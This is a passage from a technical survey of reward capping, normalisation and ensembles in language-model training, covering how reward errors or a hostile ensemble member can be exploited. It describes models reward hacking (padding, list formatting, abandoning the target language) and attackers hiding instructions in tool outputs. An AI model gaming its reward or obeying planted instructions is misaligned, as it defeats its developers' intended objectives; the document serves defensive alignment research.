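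Bargaining therefore solves the problem of inflated scores without needing a cap. But it lets each member threaten the others. A hostile member with 3% of the credence controls 3% of the resources if the members reach no deal, and destroying things often takes far fewer resources than building them. The honest members might have to give up far more than 3% of what they value to prevent the damage. Before using this method, a designer should restrict what a member can do with its share when negotiations fail.

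### Comparing the mean with the median

A practical precaution for a small ensemble is to calculate both the capped mean and the median, and to act automatically only when they choose the same option. They agree in the original seven-model example, but when two of the seven models are corrupted, the mean picks B and the median picks A. They also disagree in the animal case, where only the mean protects the animals.

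In both cases, a minority of the scores show a large difference and the majority show a smaller one in the other direction. The median gives the right answer for the corrupted models, while the mean does so for the animals, assuming the minority's stakes there are real. The agent can't tell from the scores alone which kind of case it faces, so when the two rules disagree, a person needs to find out where the minority's scores came from.

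## Capping and normalising rewards in language-model training

The rules compared so far pick one option from a list. Training a language model instead gradually shifts the probabilities of all its possible responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If that penalty alone could limit the damage from a faulty reward, a cap would add little.

### Extreme rewards and the drift penalty

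The training algorithm usually maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure from the previous section, applied to the response probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this protection depends on how common very large reward errors are. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that their probability falls quickly as their size grows, loosening the penalty lets the best-scoring models become as useful as we like. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous ones are rare but not rare enough, some models earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the starting model.

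For example, suppose the chance that a response has an error of at least t is 1/t². Errors of a million or more then occur once in 10¹² responses. If we change the model to give such a response one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before, its average reward rises by at least 1,000 or so. The divergence is only about 0.02, because 99.9% of the model's behaviour is the same. More generally, we can make the model give responses with errors of at least t with probability 1/√t. As t increases, the average reward grows without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no value of β is large enough to prevent this.

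If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by m requires a divergence of at least m²/2. A rise of 1,000 would require a divergence of at least 500,000, and a divergence penalty with β = 0.1 would stop the rise at 10.

In the heavy-tailed case, a cap limits how much rare responses can add to the average reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a response that the model gives one time in a thousand can add at most 0.001. The cap also limits the best policy, which makes each response's probability proportional to its original probability times e^(u/β), where u is the reward. No response can therefore become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was. With β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a response that used to appear once in 10¹² would appear at most about once in 45 million. Quantilisation gives a similar guarantee.

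In a capped mixture with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, an adversarial member with 3% of the weight can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(0.03/0.1), or about 1.35. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.01 raises this limit to about 20.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future rewards may differ, because heavy tails are common in the real world. Their measurements are reassuring about unintentional errors, but an adversary who supplies a reward can choose how heavy its tail is.

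### A ceiling without a floor

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a ceiling from the way engineers usually train reward models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to some reference response, and replace its reward r with the logarithm of that probability:

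u = log σ(r − r_ref).

This centred log-sigmoid never rises above 0. Far below the reference it is almost equal to r − r_ref, so it has no floor.

The ceiling leaves little incentive to keep improving responses that are already good. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw rewards multiplies the probability of the better response relative to the other by about 10, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies it by only 1.01. People would barely notice the difference in quality, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

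Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the judgments are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is therefore the logarithm of the chance that a response is good in every respect. For example, a response with a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless has the same total raw reward as one with chances of 45% and 99%. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum is higher for the balanced response.

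If rewards are capped from above but have no floor, one member can still veto a response. Suppose nine uncorrupted reward models give one response a 99% chance of being good and another a 30% chance, while a corrupted tenth model scores the first 20 below its reference and the second 5 above.

| Sum of | Good response | Poor response | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 21.4 | −2.6 | good |
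| Log-sigmoids | −20.1 | −10.8 | poor |
| Sigmoids, σ(r − r_ref) | 8.9 | 3.7 | good |

With raw rewards, the corrupted model would have to score the good response below −44 to get the poor one chosen. With the log-sigmoid, a score of −11 is enough, because the transformation flattens the nine high scores and leaves the low one almost unchanged. The transformation therefore protects against false praise but makes false condemnation more powerful. A floor of log 0.01, or about −4.6, on each transformed reward would fix the problem in this example.

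Wang and colleagues tested the method on non-adversarial objectives. They trained two reward models of 220 million parameters on half of Anthropic's datasets (44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness), then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on the other half. For each objective separately, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw one at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. But the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the small ones, so it could share some of their mistakes.

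Wang and colleagues compared the sum of transformed rewards with the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards. A response won only if it beat the starting model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum produced winning responses more often, even when they picked the best of up to 191 responses from the starting model instead of training it. Picking responses this way leaves little room for exploiting reward errors, so the "and" effect probably explains the improvement there. After longer training, models trained on the transformed reward also used fewer shortcuts, such as formatting every answer as a list or telling users to consult a professional.

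When Wang and colleagues used a reference of 0 for every prompt, the results were worse than with raw rewards. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't fix the zero point, so 0 may be a high reward for one prompt and a low one for another. Lowering an objective's reference makes that objective reach its ceiling sooner and shifts training towards the others. The reference therefore acts partly as a weight, and a designer shouldn't let an untrusted supplier choose it.

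### Keeping the reward between 0 and 1

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref) as the reward. The method is called Preference as Reward (PAR) because this quantity is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the response to the reference. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, so a member with weight w can lower a response's total by at most w. The disadvantage is that PAR gives almost the same reward to a response 5 points below the reference (0.007) as to one 50 points below (practically 0), although the first may be mediocre and the second dangerous.

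In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 prompts. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, and a reward model that picked the preferred response about 70% of the time. An AI judge then compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark, adjusting for their length, and scored each trained model out of 10 on MT-Bench. The starting model had a win rate of 50% by definition and an MT-Bench score of 4.56.

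| Method | What it does | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | no change | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Reg | penalises large values when training the reward model | 0% | 1.45 |
| ODIN | separates quality from length in the reward model | 0% | 1.36 |
| Mean and deviation | subtracts the running mean, divides by the running standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clip | cuts rewards off one running standard deviation from the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
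| Log-sigmoid | applies a ceiling but no floor | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| WARM | averages the parameters of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Min–max | rescales by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | applies a sigmoid to the centred reward | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The clip probably failed because its limits depended on the running mean. As the model learned to earn higher rewards, the mean and the limits rose, so there was always more reward to gain. In separate runs with fixed ceilings, Fu and colleagues found that lower ceilings reduced the exploitation of reward errors. Min–max rescaling did almost as well as PAR at first, but its win rate fell during a second pass through the data while PAR's stayed high.

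To explain PAR's success, Fu and colleagues emphasise the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict future rewards, which learns badly when rewards become very large. They also found that PAR scores matched the judge's preferences only up to about 0.8, so raising scores further had little value. The formal limit on how far probabilities can move doesn't explain the success, because at the β = 0.005 used in these runs, the limit was a factor of e²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶.

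On a second dataset, Gemma2-9B's win rate collapsed to zero after about 2,600 training steps with the raw reward but stayed stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improves the best version of a model reached during training. Its main benefit is giving engineers more time to stop training before the model deteriorates. To check the AI judge, two of the researchers rated 200 pairs of responses and found win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

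### How one reward dominates a group

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without a critic. It is one of the methods mentioned earlier that compare several responses to the same prompt, and it gives each response a training signal:

signal = (total reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

The algorithm makes responses with positive signals more likely and those with negative signals less likely, and limits how much each update can change their probabilities.

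As the earlier example of saturated scores showed, the division can undo a cap by turning a tiny difference into full-sized signals. This may be one reason Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from PAR under GRPO, although they attribute it to the absence of a critic. The win rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw reward and ended near 0.62 with PAR. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, reached about 0.74. With Qwen3-4B under GRPO, the raw reward did slightly better than PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81.

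When several rewards are added together, the one that varies most has the greatest influence on training. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and the training signal is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns mostly from the more variable reward.

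They demonstrated the effect by training Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability. The readability reward varied more, and the model learned to maximise it by avoiding difficult Japanese words. Eventually it wrote simple English instead of Japanese, scoring 0.99 for readability in one example. The average scores for both rewards stayed between 0.6 and 0.9, so limits of 0 and 1 would probably have made little difference. A cap restricts how unequal the spreads can be, but two rewards within the same cap can still vary by very different amounts.

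*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and three rewards. Rewards 1 and 2 rise and fall almost exactly together (correlation 0.98). Reward 3 has a correlation of only 0.11 with each of them, but its standard deviation is nine times theirs. The variance of the total reward is the sum of the three rewards' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, where covariance measures how far two rewards vary together. The total variance is 15.55, and reward 3's own variance accounts for 14.17 of it, or 91.1%.

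### Three ways to correct the imbalance

MO-GRPO applies variance normalisation to a handful of responses at a time. It subtracts the group mean from each reward separately, divides by that reward's standard deviation, and adds the results. GDPO does the same, then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as engineers add rewards. CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's sum of raw rewards and changes only the divisor. It replaces the sum of variances and covariances under the divisor's square root with the corresponding sum of correlations, so each reward's variance becomes 1.

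For the worked case, the correlation between each reward and the final signal is as follows.

| Method | Rewards 1 and 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| MO-GRPO and GDPO | 0.90 | 0.53 |

CorrGRPO reduces the denominator from 3.94 to 2.32, which makes every signal in the group 1.7 times as large, but Reward 3 still determines which responses the training encourages. Hu and colleagues show that within any group, CorrGRPO's update points in the same direction as GRPO's and differs only in size.

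MO-GRPO and GDPO normalise each reward separately. This reduces reward 3's influence but gives control to rewards 1 and 2, which are nearly identical. A hostile supplier could exploit this by submitting the same reward twice.

CorrGRPO also needs a cap more than GRPO does. Multiplying every reward by a thousand leaves GRPO's signals unchanged, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Correlations don't depend on scale, so CorrGRPO's signals would become a thousand times as large. A member with inflated scores could therefore give far more weight to the groups in which its scores vary than to the rest of the batch.

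All three methods improved results when the rewards were accurate. In the Japanese test with Llama, an AI judge preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the starting model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO. When the same model learned to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. But most of that gap came from a specific flaw in the readability reward. After Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for outputs in the wrong language, the share of such outputs fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the judge preferred their translations to the starting model's 71.5% and 74.0% of the time, respectively.

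Ichihara and colleagues also tried calculating each reward's mean and variance once, from older translation data, and keeping them fixed. This prevented the problem almost as well as recalculating them for each group, which supports the earlier advice to set the scale on a reference set before deployment. They warn that fixed values can make learning unstable if the new texts come from a different domain.

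*GDPO* points out another weakness of adding rewards before normalising them. If two responses are each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, and one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the pair the same training signals whether the other earns one reward or both. GDPO makes the signals twice as large when the other earns both. In a tool-use test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 76.3% to 80.7%.

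Its mathematics experiments show that even with normalisation, an objective's weight may not control how much it matters. The models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for a short response. Keeping responses short was much easier, so the models learned that first, often by giving up correctness. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made almost no difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed the models' behaviour.

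Making the easy reward conditional worked better. When a short response earned the length reward only if it was also correct, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a hard mathematics benchmark rose from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A designer could likewise count an untrusted reward only for responses that satisfy a trusted one. The untrusted reward could then influence the choice between acceptable responses but could never make up for an unacceptable one.

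Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming, tool use and security. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with CorrGRPO averaged 51.5% on four programming benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. In the security tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in the outputs of an agent's tools. On one benchmark, CorrGRPO reduced the rate of successful attacks on a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size from 13.5% to 6.2%. CorrGRPO doesn't alter which responses each group favours, so these improvements must come from changing how much each group contributes to training.

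### When tiny differences become large signals

Normalising rewards separately has the opposite problem to GRPO, because dividing by a very small spread magnifies noise. For example, if one reward measures correctness and another measures style, and the style reward hardly differs between four responses, normalising the style reward magnifies those small differences even if they are only noise.

| Response | Correctness | Style | Signal if added first | Signal if normalised separately |
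|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.501 | −1.00 | +0.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.499 | +1.00 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Normalising the signals separately lets a style difference of 0.002 encourage a wrong answer and discourage a correct one. A hostile member could create such a difference deliberately, and it would look like rounding error to anyone inspecting the scores. CorrGRPO would still rank the responses correctly because it keeps the raw differences in the sum.

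A simple fix is to add a constant larger than the noise to each standard deviation before dividing. These methods often add a constant such as 10⁻⁶ to avoid dividing by zero, but that is too small for this purpose. With a constant of 0.1, the style signals in the example shrink from ±1.41 to ±0.01, while the correctness signals shrink only from ±1 to ±0.83.

Leaving out the division altogether is riskier. When *GDPO* tested GRPO without it on the tool-use task, the model learned to choose tools about as accurately as with the division, but none of its outputs were correctly formatted.

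An objective that gives every response in a group the same score contributes no training signal, which can leave an adversary's reward as the only signal, as in the earlier saturation example. But an objective that has almost reached its limit can still produce a very strong signal. If 15 of 16 responses pass a safety check, each pass gets a normalised signal of +0.26 and the single failure gets −3.87. Such a large penalty is desirable for safety, where rare failures matter, but less so for a minor formatting rule.

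### Less weight for nearly satisfied objectives

The saturation-aware method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* reduces the influence of objectives that are close to their limits. It normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, and multiplies the result by the weight (1 − s)^γ described earlier, where s is the objective's average position within its range. It then rescales the signals across the batch.

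This adjustment can make training encourage a response it would otherwise discourage. Suppose the response that failed the safety check was correct, half of all responses are correct, and both objectives start with equal weights. Before the adjustment, the response's signals are −3.87 for safety and +1 for correctness, so training strongly discourages it. With γ = 1, safety's weight falls to 1/16 and correctness's to 1/2. The signals become −0.24 and +0.50, so training now encourages the unsafe response.

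The paper derives the value of γ at which the sign changes, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two original signals, divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the objectives' remaining room for improvement. Here that is log 3.87/log 8, or about 0.65. The paper's main comparison used a γ of 0.75, which is past this point. A designer should therefore exempt safety objectives from the adjustment, particularly since the paper notes that nothing in the method guarantees that a mastered objective stays mastered.

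The method did well at its intended purpose. It was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, and at most 1.7% of its responses exceeded the length limit. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, its average accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 42.6% for GDPO and 33.2% for GRPO. The next best method, SAW, which sets weights according to how much each reward varies relative to its mean, scored 47.4%. Repeated runs of both methods differed by about 2 points, so the lead over SAW is uncertain. The starting model scored 47.8%, but its answers were about two and a half times as long.

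### Tests with a corrupted reward

Most of this evidence concerns accidental faults. Wang and colleagues used reward models with ordinary learning errors, as did Fu and colleagues. *GDPO*, Ichihara and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues studied rewards with different scales, conflicting goals or different levels of difficulty. Ichihara and colleagues call one of their rewards "adversarial", but they mean that it favours shorter answers than the other does. The malicious instructions in the CorrGRPO tests targeted the agent, and the reward still correctly measured whether each attack had succeeded.

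*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* deliberately corrupted a reward. The experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with one reward for correctness and another for short responses, and set the length reward to zero for a random 10% or 30% of responses. Without corruption, training raised correctness by 9.9 to 11.7 percentage points from about 21%. The table shows how much of that improvement each method lost with corruption. DVAO is another method that adjusts weights using reward variance.

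| Method | Loss at 10% corruption | Loss at 30% corruption |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.2 points | 5.9 points |
| DVAO | 0.2 points | 10.2 points |
| SAW | 0.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.25 | 0.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | gain of 0.1 points | 2.1 points |

At 30%, DVAO lost nearly everything the model had learned. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the losses of 5.9 and 10.2 points are large enough to take seriously. They also show that a cap alone isn't enough, because every corrupted reward was 0, which is within the limits.

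The saturation-aware method did relatively well even though the corruption increased the length reward's weight. If the length reward averages 0.95, zeroing 30% of its scores at random lowers the average to about 0.67, and with γ = 0.75 the weight rises from 0.11 to 0.44. The reward then has four times as much influence despite being less reliable, but still less than the full weight it has under GDPO.

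An adversary would choose which responses to reward rather than pick them at random. For example, it could set the length reward to 0 for correct responses and 1 for incorrect ones. If half of a group's responses are correct and the two rewards have equal weight, the normalised signals cancel exactly, and the model learns nothing from that group. When this happens throughout the batch, the saturation-aware method gives both objectives the same adjustment, so its signals cancel too. This is the same one-half threshold as in the damage bound. A harder test would therefore give the corrupted reward a small share of the weight, let it depend on the other rewards, and measure how large that share has to be before training makes the model worse.

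## What experiments with reward-model ensembles show

In most experiments on reward-model ensembles, researchers train several reward models for the same task, without deliberately corrupting any of them, and test whether combining their scores makes individual mistakes harder to exploit. The results provide a lot of evidence about accidental errors, but only indirect evidence about deliberately corrupted members.

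### Two studies from 2023

To tell whether a language model is improving or just exploiting its reward, researchers need a stand-in for the true objective. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as this "gold" standard. They used it to label which response was better in pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on those labels. To imitate the frequent disagreement among human annotators, they also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of their training data.

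Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty as rules for combining the scores of several reward models. When they picked the top-scoring response from up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when some labels were flipped. With flipped labels, the mean eventually picked worse responses as the number of candidates grew, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

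They also trained the language model with PPO. With flipped labels and a single reward model, it took a drift penalty of 0.2 to stop the gold score from falling, and a penalty that strong reduced performance a lot. With an ensemble that used the minimum or the variance penalty, a drift penalty of 0.01 was enough. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

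Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models mainly on human judgments and asked where an ensemble's diversity should come from. Engineers usually build a reward model by pretraining a general language model on a large body of text and then fine-tuning it on preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This let them compare five-member ensembles that shared one pretrained model with ensembles whose members each started from a different one.

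The ensemble members were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest ones agreed with people about summaries of Reddit posts 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different responses more than half the time.

The extra diversity from separate pretraining helped. Summaries selected by the largest reward models beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, although cautious rules did slightly better for summaries when the reward models were small.

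Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the zero-point problem, which affects medians and minimums, by adding a small penalty during training. The penalty pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero, which gives the members a common reference point.

The two studies probably reached different conclusions about caution because one searched many more responses than the other. Coste and colleagues selected from up to 12,500 responses with small reward models and noisy labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64. A larger search turns up more responses that one member badly overrates, which a cautious rule guards against. Neither study tested a cap or included a member that deliberately scored good responses low, so their evidence for taking the minimum score doesn't apply to an ensemble with an adversary.

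### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues found five behaviors that ensembles failed to prevent, even with separately pretrained members. Models they trained to be helpful began writing lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were formatted as lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and three of its members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the posts. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false.

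In each case, the members had learned to associate the same feature with high reward, and optimisation pushed that feature far beyond anything in the training data. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline examples, where small differences between them change the result. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction and so agree.

The amount of exploitation measured also depended on the judge. It was lower with a larger T5 reward model, fine-tuned on the same preference data as the ensemble, than with a prompted PaLM 2 that had not seen the data, probably because the T5 model shared some of the ensemble's mistakes.

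A fault in the data can have the same effect. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, and people found the bug only through manual inspection, months after release. Members of an ensemble trained on the uncorrected data would all have learned from the same faulty labels, however many members there were.

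### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

Later work has mostly tried to get the benefit of an ensemble with fewer resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three separate reward models with a single network that has three output layers. Both reached similar gold scores during PPO training. The single network is a useful substitute when the errors are accidental, but an attacker who corrupts the shared network corrupts all three outputs at once, so the damage bound has to count them as one source.

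In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained one reward model with eight internal sub-networks and merged these into an ordinary network. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, their best versions generally earned higher gold scores than four-member ensembles using any of the three rules from Coste and colleagues. The merged model's gold score still declined after its peak, and the gold model had learned from the same preference data, which makes its scores weaker evidence. On a separate test of which answers people find helpful, the ensembles were right about 55% of the time, the best merged model 57.6%, and the single reward model 44.6%. The single model was a weak baseline, since guessing would be right 50% of the time.

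Another approach needs only one reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how far the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign of a response's signal in GRPO-style training, and give less weight to fragile signals. The distance is

|signal| / (distance of the response's features from the group average).

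Suppose two responses both have a signal of 0.5, but their features lie 1 and 10 units from the average. Dividing the signal by these numbers gives distances of 0.5 and 0.05. If the designer allows for changes of up to 0.04, the method multiplies the first signal by 1 − 0.04/0.5 = 0.92 and the second by 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2.

In most of the tests, this method beat the others, including an ensemble with a variance penalty. It can't replace independent members when one reward model may be adversarial, because a corrupted model can be wrong with high confidence, and its signals would then keep nearly their full weight.

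### How quickly averaging helps

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why ensembles help and the limits of that help. Its theorem covers bounded rewards and members from independent training runs. If the members' errors average out to zero across all possible runs, training on the mean of n members gives a result that approaches that of training on the true objective. The gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as many members.

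If the errors of the possible training runs don't average to zero, the ensemble converges just as quickly on the wrong objective. Suppose runs overrate lists by 0.2 on average. An ensemble of a thousand members will estimate that inflated reward very precisely, and the language model will learn to write lists.

The theorem rests on an inequality that gives caps a role in averaging. The loss from training on one reward instead of another is at most

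C × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (typical distance between the two rewards).

Both quantities are measured over the starting model's responses. In the worst case, C is e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score and β is the drift penalty. Scores from 0 to 1 can be shifted to run from −0.5 to 0.5, so M is 0.5.

With β = 1, C is about 2.7. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 and members' scores typically vary by 0.1 between runs, an ensemble of five loses at most 2.7 × 0.2 × 0.1/√5, or about 0.024, compared with one of unlimited size. If the scores could span a range ten times as wide, C would be about 22,000 and the bound would be too loose to be useful for an ensemble of any practical size.

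A weak drift penalty has the same effect. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, C is about 220,000, and guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would take about two billion members. Real ensembles of five clearly do better than this worst case, so it is a poor predictor of their performance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments to measure how large C is in practice.

### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

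Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a designer can't detect the members' shared errors by measuring how much the members disagree. They split the members' errors into a part that cancels when we average the scores and a part that remains, and show that disagreement measures only the part that cancels.

Suppose each of n members has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. If no member is consistently more generous than the others on a given prompt, then

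variance of the mean's error = σ²[1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n],

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n.

The two add up to σ², so for a given size of error, more disagreement between members is a good sign. The table uses σ² = 1. Its last column gives the number of fully independent members that would do as well as the five.

| Correlation ρ | Error left with 5 members | Error left with 100 members | Disagreement among 5 members | Independent equivalent of 5 members |
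|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5 between members' errors, increasing the ensemble from five members to a hundred removes only about a sixth of the remaining error. Afrin and Shihab found that ensembles of four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56.

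Selection then favors responses that the remaining error overrates. If v is the variance of the mean's error and the errors are light-tailed, the top response out of K will be overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average. With a σ of 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 and five members, that limit is 0.18 for 16 responses and 0.34 for 12,500. An unlimited number of members would lower the second figure only to 0.31.

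A small example shows why the scores alone aren't enough. Five reward models compare a padded response, whose true quality is 0.50, with a plain one, whose true quality is 0.70. All five overrate padding by 0.30, and each also makes its own small errors.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
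| Plain | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The models' individual errors cancel in the mean, but their shared error remains. The median, like the mean, is 0.80 for the padded response and 0.70 for the plain one, and the minimums are 0.70 and 0.60. A variance penalty lowers both by the same amount because their scores are equally spread out. Every rule therefore picks the padded response, even though it is worse. The ensemble would give the same ten scores if the padded response really had a quality of 0.80, so no calculation on these scores can distinguish the two cases.

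A cap doesn't help here either. All the scores are already between 0 and 1. Lowering the ceiling to 0.75 still leaves the padded response ahead, by 0.74 to 0.69, and lowering it to 0.60 makes the two responses tie. In the damage bound, members that share a mistake count together, so if four of five equally weighted members overrate padding, e is 0.8 and the bound is 4, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. A low ceiling can't make training favor the unpadded response, but it may slow the damage, because a model gains nothing by padding further once its scores reach the limit. Fu and colleagues saw less exploitation with lower ceilings.

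Finding a shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a test of whether an answer is correct. Afrin and Shihab show that a single stronger judge isn't enough, because random noise in its scores looks exactly like an error that all the members share. They suggest using two measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a judge from a different family of models. On open-ended prompts, the scores of the two learned judges they tried had a correlation of −0.21, so it is unclear what either judge was measuring.

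The experiments also compared combination rules on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and each rule combined five reward models to choose among them. For about 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

| Rule | Share of problems where it picked a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
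| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Variance penalty | 10.8% |

With so few problems, the differences between the rules for combining members could easily be due to chance. Averaged over every possible panel, five-member ensembles beat single members by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The ensemble also overrated the winning answer by less. All the rules missed most of the correct answers, so the members' shared weaknesses mattered far more than the choice of rule.

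### Corrupted preference data

People who label preferences often don't notice when their answers are swapped. Wu asked 50 participants to choose the better of two responses, then sometimes showed them the one they had rejected as if they had picked it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many explained why the response they had rejected was better.

To see how such errors affect a reward model, Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a standard dataset. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses for an 86-million-parameter model, while a 2-billion-parameter model lost half its gap at about 33%. Yet flipping 10% lowered the usual accuracy measure by less than a percentage point. Errors in close comparisons did far more harm than the same number in clear-cut ones, so a second annotator is most worth paying for when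 the comparison is close.

A short calculation gives a similar threshold. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two responses are nearly equal, the chance that people prefer the better one exceeds one half by about a quarter of the reward gap. Randomly flipping a share p of the labels multiplies that excess by 1 − 2p, and the learned gap shrinks by the same factor. The gap halves at 25% corruption, a level between Wu's two results.

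In a raw sum, a member whose labels are a quarter wrong would have about half its normal influence on close decisions, because its scores are closer together. Normalising by range restores its full influence despite the wrong labels, so a designer should set each member's weight from tests against trusted labels and not assume that members with equal ranges should have equal weights.

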